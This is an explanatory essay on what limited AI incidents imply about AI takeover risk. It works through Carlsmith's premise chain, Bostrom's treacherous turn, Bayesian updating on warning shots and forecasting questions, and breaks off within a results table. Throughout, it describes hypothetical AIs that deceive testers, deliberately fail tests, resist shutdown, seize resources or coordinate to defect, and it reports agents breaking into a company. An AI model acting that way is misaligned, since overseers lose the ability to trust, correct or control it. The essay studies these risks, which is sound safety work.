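# What Limited AI Incidents Can Show About the Risk of an AI Takeover

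## The takeover argument and how a small incident could bear on it

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems actively seize power from humanity. For most of the idea's history, people argued about it from theory alone. Baum noted in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024) that earlier research dealt largely with hypothetical future systems. People can now also draw on real incidents. Companies run AI agents, which are AI models that take many steps with software tools to complete a task, and some agents have done things that their operators neither asked for nor wanted. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

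A sub-catastrophic incident is a real episode in which an AI system acted against its operators' intentions and did limited harm or none. An example would be an AI agent breaking into a company and being discovered by the staff, with nobody harmed. Because a break-in is not a smaller version of a takeover, it can make a takeover seem more or less likely only through an argument that connects the two. This section therefore starts with that argument.

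### Six premises and their product

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by a philosopher then working at the foundation Open Philanthropy, splits the takeover argument into a premise chain of six steps. Carlsmith gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps hold, then multiplies the probabilities together. The steps concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to work out what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

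| Premise | What it claims about the years to 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People will be able to build APS systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
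| Harmful power-seeking | Some systems in use will seek power because of faults in their objectives, and will together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Escalation | That power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power will drastically reduce what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

The labels adapt those in Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which restates the premises as unconditional claims. The conditions matter a good deal for the arithmetic. The 40% for escalation is the chance of escalation in a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, not a direct estimate for the world as it stands.

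Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. Using low and high values for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. The total is also a lower bound of sorts, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% without changing the probabilities of the individual premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's future, though that figure has no 2070 deadline and is not calculated from the six premises. The calculations below use the 2021 numbers because they include a probability for each premise.

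Behaviour is misaligned when the system's objectives cause it to go against what the designers intended. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has made a mistake, but its objectives may be sound. Carlsmith compares two bad employees, one who gives a poor presentation and one who steals from the firm. Only the thief is like a misaligned system. The distinction matters for interpreting incidents, because a news report that an agent was somewhere it shouldn't have been rarely includes enough detail to tell a mistake from misalignment.

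Disempowerment here means that humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) calls this kind of loss disenfranchisement and distinguishes it from domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, and from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives for themselves. Disempowerment could also happen without an AI takeover, if a few humans used AI to seize power over everyone else or if the world grew too complicated for people to steer.

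### Why a system with an ordinary goal might seek power

The argument depends on a claim about motive. Carlsmith and Bales both use "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. A system that plans in pursuit of a faulty objective will therefore tend to have a reason to get and keep power, almost whatever the objective is. This claim is usually called instrumental convergence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, following Steve Omohundro, listed the intermediate goals it covers. The behaviours at issue in the incidents of 2026 are acquiring resources, resisting control and deceiving operators.

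Resources are the easiest case. Money, computing power and access to other people's machines help with nearly any task, and more of them usually helps more, so Bales thinks a goal-driven system might seek more than a modest amount. OpenAI saw a small example of this when it trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith cites the experiment but adds that it is unclear how much planning the players did, and that nobody was trying to discourage them from taking the objects.

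The reason to resist control is just as general. If operators switch a system off or retrain it to pursue something else, it stops pursuing its current objective, which usually makes that objective less likely to be achieved. The incentives to gain resources and resist control also give a system reason to deceive its operators, who could take back those resources and shut it down if they knew its objective. Because deployment gives a system more influence, one with long-term objectives also has reason to behave well in tests before release, whatever it would do afterwards.

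This argument is probably weaker than it first looks. Carlsmith imagines an AI with faulty objectives that runs an electrical grid, and in certain storms it supplies town A and lets town B go dark. The system is misaligned and the result may be serious, but it doesn't try to take over more computers or stop engineers from overriding it. Training might produce many systems like that, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they can see. Carlsmith replies that such a system would have to plan with a good model of the world while consistently overlooking plans that would work, which sounds hard to arrange. Even so, he lists this part of the argument among the places where his own concepts are most likely to mislead, and Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

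A second objection is that most people are not especially power-hungry. Carlsmith replies that few people find it worthwhile to try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Power-seeking therefore depends on how hard power is to get. By the same reasoning, when an agent breaks into something, the episode may reflect weak security at least as much as the agent's objectives.

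### Which premises a break-in can test

A real incident is evidence mainly about alignment difficulty and harmful power-seeking. Somebody trained a system with current methods and did not want it to break into companies, but it broke into one. Carlsmith thinks that if early agents lie to people or get out of a sandbox (a computer environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems), that is important evidence about how well the methods used to develop them work. An incident tells us less about feasibility and incentives, and the products that companies sell are better evidence about those.

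A small incident is only loose evidence even for the premises it fits best. The premise about alignment difficulty compares two engineering problems, and a single failure shows that developers did not solve the harder one on that occasion, which is far from showing that they can't. The premise about harmful power-seeking has a threshold of $1 trillion in 2021 dollars, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. An intrusion that costs its victim $10 million is the right kind of event, but it reaches only one hundred-thousandth of that threshold.

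A limited incident, by definition, did not escalate to the disempowerment of humanity. It leaves open what a more capable agent would have done, or what the same agent would have done against a weaker defence. Carlsmith stresses that getting and keeping power is a large step beyond seeking it. A system would need computing power, money, secrecy and probably human labour, and it would have to hold on to them against opponents who by then have AI of their own. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) likewise lists the claim that misaligned systems will seek power separately from the claim that their doing so will lead to permanent disempowerment.

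Bales argues that AI systems could acquire a great deal of power, in the sense of being able to achieve things, without humans losing any, just as a researcher who cures cancer can grow rich without making anyone else weaker. Disempowerment requires further assumptions, for instance that force serves the systems better than trade, which is doubtful where humans can retaliate with AI systems on their side. The scope of the systems' goals also matters. A system that must give advice on one share trade in the next minute has little use for control of civilisation, while one that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might have a great deal. The most radical forms of disempowerment require AI to become extremely powerful, and Bales considers the arguments that it will speculative.

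This suggests that evidence about escalation would come from what an agent does once its task is done. An agent that breaks into a server to finish its task and then stops has a narrow goal, but one that goes on collecting access would be much more worrying. Capabilities matter too. Baum lists seven characteristics that a takeover may require, which are dangerous goals and six capabilities: amplifying one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A break-in demonstrates hacking and perhaps some planning, but it may provide no evidence about the rest.

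### How much to update

The standard way to turn an observation into a change of probability is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. One converts the starting probability to odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 40% probability for the escalation premise is odds of 40 to 60. Suppose a particular break-in is twice as likely if the premise is true as if it is false, perhaps because companies watch their agents badly and attackers tend to beat defenders in a world where it is true. The break-in then doubles the odds to 80 to 60, a probability of 57%. With the other five premises unchanged, the total rises from 5.1% to 7.3%. If the break-in is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the probabilities stay the same, however alarming the incident is.

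The ratio can also fall below 1. If the company's defenders had caught the agent within the hour and repaired everything by evening, and such a clean recovery were half as likely where escalation holds, the 40% would drop to 25% and the total to 3.2%. The same headline can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on which details the description of the incident includes.

An incident supports the escalation premise only to the extent that it is more likely if the premise is true than if it is false. When people hear that an agent has broken into a company, they notice that this is what one would expect if AI were on course for a takeover, but they less often ask how likely it would be if AI were not. With very many agents at work, at least one break-in may be close to certain either way. If the chance of at least one is 95% if the premise is true and 90% if it is false, the likelihood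 ratio is about 1.06, and learning that a break-in occurred raises the probability of the premise from 40% to 41%. The bare fact of an incident is then almost no evidence. How far the agent got and what it did when someone tried to stop it could be more informative.

The same method applies to the premises that incidents test more directly. A likelihood ratio of 2 on alignment difficulty, which also starts at 40%, raises the total to 7.3% again. On harmful power-seeking, it raises the premise from 65% to 79% and the total to 6.2%. Even if incidents made both premises certain, the total would reach only about 20% with Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged. If feasibility and incentives were certain as well, it would reach 38%, which is 40% for escalation times 95% for catastrophe. Anyone who uses incidents to argue for a higher total has to argue that they bear on escalation itself.

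The decimals in these figures are not very reliable. The increase from 5.1% to 7.3% falls within the range over which Carlsmith's central estimate varied from day to day. The arithmetic is useful because it requires anyone who claims that an incident changed the odds to say which premise it affected and defend the ratio.

### Warning shots and the chance to correct course

So far, this section has treated an incident only as evidence about existing risk. An incident can also change the risk through how people respond to it. This response effect must be kept separate from what the incident reveals, because an incident can be bad news about alignment and still leave the world safer if people respond well.

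Carlsmith expected such episodes. He thinks that if alignment is a real problem, weaker systems will probably misbehave first, in settings where people can correct them. He calls these early cases warning shots, meaning incidents short of catastrophe that reveal a danger while there is still time to act. He thinks they ought to worry people a great deal, and that it is better to have them early. One reason he put the probability of harmful power-seeking at 65% rather than higher is that he expected a good number of warning shots beforehand, so that the premise comes true only if people fail to respond adequately. The first few incidents would not greatly surprise a reader who shares that expectation, but they leave open whether people will respond adequately.

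There is a fair case for optimism. Carlsmith found it plausible that failures would grow more severe, with deployed systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and that humans would still contain them. High-profile failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, or even bans that would otherwise seem out of the question. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, plausibly by more than was beneficial.

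He nonetheless thought it overoptimistic to rely on this. People can recognise a problem without solving it, and some fixes only hide it. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying may end up with one that tells only the lies nobody detects. Some companies or states will continue because they think the risk is lower or the rewards are greater than others do, and their rivals will feel pressure to follow. He compared this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote. If AI capabilities rise very fast, there may be little time between the first serious warning and the arrival of the systems it concerned.

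In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay written while he was at Anthropic, Carlsmith returns to whether societies could slow AI development. He thinks political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and he is more hopeful about regulation within a country than about restraint between countries, though not very hopeful about either. He sketches a race between two states in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing looks sensible if the rival is rushing, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so a government might well hold back too, even without a treaty. However, a government that does not believe in the danger will rush whatever its rival does. A break-in at a well-known company could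 conceivably change such a government's mind even if theoretical arguments had not.

More capable AI systems can better predict which attempts to gain power people would detect and undo, so Carlsmith expects fewer warning shots as capabilities rise, even if the underlying problem remains. If several years with few incidents followed a bad one, developers might have fixed their methods, or the agents might have become better at judging their chances of success. In the extreme case, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on humans once it is strong enough to succeed.

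## The claim that a dangerous AI would show no warning signs

If an AI takeover would come by a treacherous turn, years of good behaviour by AI systems are weak evidence of safety, and it is fair to ask what would be stronger evidence. Some critics, including the startup Mechanize in an essay, argue that people who believe in the danger expect no warning signs, so their view can hardly be refuted. Whether these critics are right depends on what Bostrom predicted and on a rule of probability that limits what anyone can conclude from the absence of warning signs.

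### Bostrom's story

Bostrom set out the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage also available separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. His scenario begins some decades before the danger, as AI systems come to run trains, cars and military vehicles, mostly well. Occasionally a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic or a drone fires on civilians, and investigators blame the AI's errors of judgement. Some people want tighter regulation, while others want smarter systems that make fewer mistakes. The industry keeps growing, and engineers build the smarter systems. Cars then crash less often, military robots kill fewer bystanders, and people conclude that smarter AIs are safer.

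Later in the scenario, a research group gets close to general machine intelligence. It tests its system in a sandbox, where the system behaves well, and its behavior improves as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who still objects is in a weak position because earlier alarms proved false, the statistics show a clear trend towards safety, whole industries and many scientific careers depend on going ahead, and the test results are excellent. The researchers let the system out of the sandbox, and it takes over.

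The people in this story read the data correctly. Up to a certain level of intelligence, smarter AIs are safer because they make fewer mistakes. Beyond that level, greater intelligence makes an AI more dangerous because it can get what it wants despite opposition. Bostrom adds that the AI becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter, until it strikes "without warning or provocation".

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides an AI's path to takeover into three stages. At low intelligence, the AI's values differ from those people want it to have, but this doesn't matter because it can only do simple tasks that people want done. At an intermediate level, it realises that its values are different, that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on them, and that it can pretend to have the values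 they want. At a high level, it takes control and pursues the values it had all along.

Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. In one variant he describes, an AI doesn't mind being shut down because it expects the programmers to build a successor with a similar goal. It might even malfunction on purpose in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something and trust the next system more.

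In the other variant, the AI deceives no one until late in the scenario, if at all. Its final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money, and it gets better at both. Eventually it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. If people could still stop it, it might hide this idea until they no longer could.

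### Silence at the end, not throughout

Bostrom therefore predicts warning signs early on but not later. In his scenario, widely reported fatal accidents come first, and the warning signs stop once a system is clever enough to know how people would react if they saw its goals. A prediction of no warning signs at any stage would be easier to refute, because a single well-documented case of a weak AI caught grabbing power would count heavily against it. Bostrom's prediction is compatible with such early incidents, but it fits badly with a record in which incidents become more frequent and more serious as systems become more capable.

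The early accidents in Bostrom's story, however, are all mistakes. The truck misjudged the traffic and was not trying to hit anyone. In Carlsmith's comparison, these systems are like an employee who gives a poor presentation, and nobody catches a thief until it is too late. A reader could reasonably take Bostrom to predict that early systems will be visibly incompetent but that none will visibly show bad intent at any stage. On that reading, an agent caught knowingly working around its operators would fit his story less well than a car crash does. He doesn't rule out such a case, but nothing in the passage gives a reason to expect it.

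### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would behave well during testing so that it would be released. Engineers could therefore run many trials in a realistic simulation, see good behavior in all of them, and still release a dangerous AI.

*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares this answer to one that some philosophers of religion give to the problem of evil. The problem starts from cases of apparently pointless suffering, such as William Rowe's example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. The argument is that the suffering does not seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "does not seem" to "probably isn't". They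 say that people know only some of the goods and evils there are and have no good reason to think that these are representative of the rest, so God could have reasons that people cannot grasp.

Danaher, a legal scholar, thinks Bostrom blocks the same kind of inference that sceptical theists do. A tester infers that an AI is benevolent because it seems benevolent, and Bostrom objects that the AI may be following a longer-term plan than people can understand. Danaher thinks the similarity holds despite some differences. God is supposed to be maximally intelligent, whereas an AI would only be much more intelligent than we are. Believers also hold that God created everything, so that everything is some evidence of what God intends. And sceptical theists explain away apparent evil, while Bostrom explains away apparent good.

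Danaher also considers whether Bostrom really means that no amount of testing could show an AI to be safe, and finds the book unclear on this. Bostrom uses the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling AI. He imagines systems that deliberately fail hard tests to hide how capable they are, and that adjust their own thinking in case programmers are monitoring it. He leaves one chance to catch such an AI, a brief moment he calls the "conception of deception", when it first realises that it needs to deceive. Even then, the AI might quickly hide that it has had the thought.

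The main objection to sceptical theism is that its scepticism extends to our judgments about how to act. Suppose you find a small child tied to a tree and bleeding badly. Obviously you should help. But a sceptical theist has to admit that, for all anyone knows, the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good, and so seems to have no grounds for confidence that helping is right. Critics think this consequence shows that the view is mistaken somewhere, not that we should do nothing.

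Danaher argues that accepting the possibility of a treacherous turn has similar consequences. The practical one is that people would have to treat every AI system with deep and perhaps paralysing suspicion. The epistemic one is that they could no longer learn what they normally learn from watching a machine work. An AI can hide its abilities as well as its intentions, so a dangerous one might already exist. Danaher's 2015 examples of systems that might have been waiting to act were Google's self-driving car and Watson, an IBM program known for playing a television quiz.

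He thinks there are two possible responses to this result. The first is to treat it as a reductio, a proof that an idea is wrong because it leads to absurdity. Engineers rely on the past behaviour of AI systems all the time, and so far this has worked reasonably well. Doubting this practice looks like applying David Hume's doubt about induction only to AI. Hume argued that no number of past sunrises entitles anyone to infer that the sun will rise tomorrow, and people rightly ignore this when they make plans.

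The other option is to accept the reasoning and worry much more than Bostrom seems to. If a superintelligence could act in ways that people can't anticipate, and tests in a contrived environment reveal little about it, then the sensible policy is to shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already turned against people. The benefits of AI would not justify continuing, because nobody could tell whether a system that is useful today will do more good than harm in the long run. Danaher does not choose between these conclusions. He wants people in the debate to say how remote a possibility must be before they are entitled to disregard it.

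### Which systems the argument covers

The most damaging reply to Danaher's paper concerns Watson and the self-driving car. According to Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, objected that people know enough about how existing AI systems work to be fairly confident that none of them had reached the point of a treacherous turn. Danaher conceded that he had taken his argument too far.

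The argument that a dangerous AI would show no warning signs applies only to systems that can deceive their testers, so accepting it doesn't require doubting the good behaviour of machines in general. To deceive its testers, a system has to know that they are testing it, foresee what they will do if it fails, and sustain the deception. Watson could do none of these things, so its good behaviour was ordinary evidence about Watson.

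Danaher held on to one important point, that nobody has a good idea of what to look for when a system crosses the threshold, and people trying to build a superintelligence could easily cross it without noticing.

Sotala could easily give this assurance about a quiz program, but it is much harder to give about agents that make and carry out plans.

Good behaviour is some evidence of safety even for systems above the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound system passes a safety test 95% of the time, a faulty system that can't deceive passes 50% of the time, and a faulty system that can deceive passes 95% of the time. Ten independent passes cut the odds of a faulty system that can't deceive, relative to a sound one, by a factor of about 600, but leave the odds of one that can deceive unchanged. Testing therefore almost rules out faulty systems that can't deceive, and how reassuring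 that is depends on how likely a deceptive one was to begin with.

Sotala's reply does not cover the AI that wants to please its sponsor, since that AI passes its early tests honestly. But it raises the more familiar worry that a system may act differently once it has options that no test offered. Testers can partly deal with that by offering more options.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disputes the middle stage of Bostrom's account. To get through it, an AI must learn which of its behaviours people dislike and how to fake the behaviour they want. Goertzel expects it to do something visibly bad before it has learned both, because lies get complicated quickly and the people checking them are still smarter than the AI at this stage. Baum and colleagues call this view the sordid stumble. They add that the outcome depends on how hard people look for deception, because even an unskilled deceiver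 can succeed if nobody is trying to catch it.

### Why silence and sabotage can't both be ominous

In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, explains the relevant rule of probability with a story about witch trials. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They treated an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also treated a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. They took both fear and calm in prison as further proof. Yudkowsky points out that anyone following a single case would see only one branch of this reasoning, while Spee had seen enough cases to know all of them.

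Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation that either happens or doesn't. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H given that E has happened. The equation makes your current probability of H a weighted average of the probabilities you would hold if E happened and if it didn't. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if E would raise the probability of H, the absence of E must lower it. The rise and the fall, each multiplied by its chance of occurring, must also be equal. Suppose you are 95% sure that there will be an AI incident next year, and an incident would raise your estimate of takeover risk by 1 percentage point. A year without one must then lower your estimate by 19 points.

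Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), applies this to an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942, about eleven weeks after Pearl Harbor, Earl Warren testified to a congressional committee about people of Japanese descent in California. He was then the state's attorney general, although the essay calls him governor. The FBI and the military had found no evidence of sabotage, according to the Los Angeles Times (2021). Warren called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" (*Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*, 1942). It convinced him that a fifth column, a hidden organisation of enemy supporters, had timed its attack for a later date.

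Warren reasoned in much the same way about the lack of informants. About 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs had told him that no Japanese resident had ever given them information about disloyalty. He found this almost unbelievable and offered it as a reason why officials could not tell who was loyal. He did not mention in his answer that there might have been little to report. The government later interned Japanese Americans.

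Yudkowsky objects that a fifth column might well hold back from sabotage, but sabotage is even less likely if there is no fifth column. Months without sabotage must therefore lower the probability that one exists, though perhaps not by much.

Several readers who commented on the essay thought this was unfair to Warren, and his testimony gives them some support. Suppose there were either no saboteurs, scattered saboteurs acting on their own, or a disciplined organisation waiting for an invasion. Months without sabotage are strong evidence against scattered saboteurs, so they make the other two possibilities more likely. Warren said an organisation would wait because sporadic sabotage would put Californians and the federal authorities on alert and ruin any serious attack. He also claimed that the Axis powers had used fifth columns against every country they fought, which, if true, would have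 made one likely from the start.

This version is valid, but it implies that a small act of sabotage would be evidence against the existence of the disciplined organisation. One commenter wished that somebody at the hearing had asked Warren what he would count as evidence that no fifth column existed. He probably would not have counted a burnt warehouse.

### An example with two routes to takeover

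The same reasoning applies to AI if a takeover could happen in two ways, one with early signs and one without. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and the results are rounded.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of a visible incident | After an incident | After no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with early signs | 10% | 90% | 17.6% | 2.0% |
| Takeover without early signs | 10% | 20% | 3.9% | 16.3% |
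| No takeover | 80% | 50% | 78.4% | 81.6% |
| Either kind of takeover | 20% | 55% | 21.6% | 18.4% |

Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of an incident gives 9%, 2% and 40%, which add up to a 51% chance of seeing an incident at all. Dividing each number by 51% gives the new probabilities in the fourth column. The last column works the same way with the chances of no incident.

An incident raises the estimated total risk from 20% to 21.6%, and the absence of one lowers it to 18.4%. The takeover argument is nearly unfalsifiable in the sense that both outcomes have likelihood ratios close to one (1.1 and 0.9). This happens even if everyone reasons honestly, because the two versions of the hypothesis lead to opposite expectations about incidents.

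Whether an incident occurs changes the relative likelihood of the two routes to takeover far more than the total probability of takeover. Takeover with early signs and takeover without them start out equally likely. After an incident, takeover with early signs is 4.5 times as likely as takeover without them, and after no incident it is one eighth as likely. This matters because developers can learn from failures if dangerous systems show early signs, but otherwise they need safeguards that work without a failure to learn from.

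The small change in the total also depends on splitting it evenly between takeover with and without early signs. For someone who puts 15% on takeover without early signs and 5% on takeover with them, an incident should be reassuring, since it lowers the total from 20% to 15.8%, while a quiet period raises it to 23.8%. If those two figures are swapped, an incident raises the total to 26.6% and a quiet period lowers it to 12.1%. So someone who is sure that a dangerous AI would show no early signs can't consistently treat every incident as evidence that takeover is more likely.

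Suppose the chances in the table apply separately to each of two years. Two years with incidents raise the total from 20% to 29.8%, but two quiet years also raise it, to 24.5%. Only a mixed record, with incidents in one year but not the other, lowers it, to 11.1%. This looks like the reasoning of Spee's accusers, but the rule still holds, because a mixed record has a 45% chance and the average over all the outcomes is still 20%. In this example a safe world produces incidents in about half of all years, so two years with incidents or two quiet years look less like a safe world. Someone can therefore worry about both incidents and silence without making a mistake, provided they can say which record would be reassuring.

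Bostrom's scenario doesn't fit neatly into either route, because he expects accidents at first and then a period without them. Someone who believes it would therefore find little reassurance in a year with few accidents after a year with many.

### Would early attempts be clumsy?

How to split the probability between the routes depends largely on whether an AI with bad goals would act too soon. One reason it might is that companies frequently retrain and replace their models, so a model that expects a successor with different goals may lose its only chance by waiting. In the discussion of his post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a deceptive AI that isn't sure it has enough power to succeed but acts anyway, because a replacement or a rival AI might otherwise take the opportunity away.

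Hubinger himself doubts that this will happen. He expects advanced AI systems to be very similar, so a replacement would probably also be deceptive and have similar goals. A model might then have little need to hurry, much like Bostrom's AI that doesn't mind being shut down. His main critic in the discussion asks why misaligned goals should be so alike. If training goes wrong in a slightly different way each time, each model would have its own goals and a reason to act before it is replaced.

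The number of copies also affects how likely a warning sign is. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of misjudging its position on any given task, and companies run 100,000 such tasks, at least one premature attempt is almost certain. But this assumes the copies err independently. Hubinger thinks systems with the same goals could coordinate to defect together at the best moment, and that this would be much harder for people to recover from.

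Abilities may also develop unevenly. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes competence at taking over the world, at deception, and at knowing whether one could take over yet. If AI systems become good at deceiving people and at judging their own chances before they are able to take over, the first attempt will probably succeed, even if every ability improves gradually. But an agent that is excellent at hacking and poor at judging its chances would try too early and fail. Goertzel's argument in effect assumes that skill at deception comes late.

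Kokotajlo's best example against early warnings is a mutiny. A ship's captain who suspects the crew may get no warning, because sailors who plan to mutiny are smart enough to keep quiet until enough of the crew has turned against the captain. The mutiny can come as a surprise even if the sailors' ability and disloyalty don't change suddenly. The example is a good answer to anyone who expects a series of failed takeovers before a successful one. It is less clear that it shows there would be no warning signs of any kind. Mutineers have to recruit, and any sailor they approach could inform on them, though copies of one model might not need to recruit. A crew that keeps its planned mutiny secret can also give other warning signs, such as stealing from the stores.

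Hubinger's critic is thinking of that sort of smaller offence, in which an AI does something harmful and gets away with it for a time, rather than of failed attempts to take over the world. An AI might, for example, trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. People deceive each other like this constantly, and the critic sees no reason why AI systems wouldn't. Kokotajlo replies that the executive would try to get the money back or shut the AI down, so an AI with larger ambitions would have reason not to do it. But he allows that an AI might use the money to put itself beyond the executive's reach, or might have a short-term goal that it can achieve before anyone notices, and not care what happens afterwards.

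Systems with short-term goals are therefore the most likely to cause early incidents, and they also have the least reason to want control of the world. An incident caused by one of them shows that developers failed to give it the goals they wanted, but it is little evidence of whether a more ambitious system would have waited to act.

The two also disagreed about what counts as a warning shot. Kokotajlo had assumed that it would have to kill someone or cause millions of dollars in losses, because he was asking what would alarm people. His opponent counted anything that could create a consensus among experts, including deception that developers catch during training. Hubinger thought developers would probably catch a clumsily deceptive model during training and not release it. If so, the early signs would appear in laboratories, and the public might not see any. The chances in the table above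 would be very different depending on whether a warning shot means a failed takeover, a large theft or a lie that a developer catches in testing.

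## Forecasters who said in advance how much a warning shot would move them

Kokotajlo and his opponent disagreed about warning shots partly because they had different incidents in mind. Forecasters can avoid this by writing down, before anything happens, what would count as a warning shot and how far it would change their estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people predict events, ran two such projects on AI between 2022 and 2023.

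### Turning worries into questions

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term events, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. Extinction is a narrower outcome than an AI takeover, which people could survive, so the answers apply only roughly to takeover.

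The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used the results to help pick a shortlist. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. A separate group of 11 experts had less time, so each answered only three or six questions chosen at random.

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%. The researchers had picked people with opposed views, and they found many of the experts through the project's funder and the effective altruism community. In an earlier tournament with a broader group of experts, the median estimate was 3%.

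### What would count as a warning shot

The power-seeking question asks whether, by 2050, AI developers will attempt "to disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation". The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop, and the developers may act by choice or because a regulator makes them. Before that, the system must have done at least one of these things autonomously:

- requisitioned a large amount of computing power
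- opened or taken over a bank account or crypto wallet
- tried to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
- infiltrated the control system of a factory or of infrastructure
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons
- taken steps to propagate itself, or to get round attempts to curtail its activities
- engaged in hacking or cyberattacks

The administrative disempowerment question has a deadline of 2030 and much higher thresholds. It requires AI systems to do at least one of these things in a single country:

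- cut off at least 1% of the population from a meaningful part of their money, or domestic owners from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP, for a year or more
- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election in a liberal democracy
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
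- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year

For comparison, American laws that stop people with felony convictions from voting exclude about 2.5% of the voting-age population. The wording doesn't require the AI to disobey anyone, so a government that deliberately used AI to run an enormous blacklist would meet it. That would be better evidence about the government than about whether developers can align AI.

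### Value of information

An event that would transform a forecast but will almost certainly never happen is not very useful to watch for. Neither is a likely event that would change nothing. McCaslin and colleagues combine the likelihood of an event and the size of the update in a measure called value of information. With H for extinction and E for the event, it is

value of information = P(E) × D(P(H | E), P(H)) + P(not E) × D(P(H | not E), P(H))

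where D measures how far a new probability q is from an old probability p:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The most valuable thing to learn is whether H is true, so the researchers express each score as a percentage of the score for learning that.

For example, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of administrative disempowerment at 0.5%, but said that administrative disempowerment would raise the extinction estimate to 10%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate has to fall to about 0.05% for the weighted average to stay at 0.1%. The jump to 10% has a D of 0.367, which contributes 0.0018 after multiplying by the 0.5% chance. The fall to 0.05% contributes another 0.0002, for a total of 0.0020. The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is 0.0079, so the question scores 25%.

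The main results for the warning shots are below. The multiplier is the average factor by which each event would raise a person's estimate of extinction risk.

| Event | Group | Chance of the event | Multiplier | Share of maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | Experts | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| | Superforecasters | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
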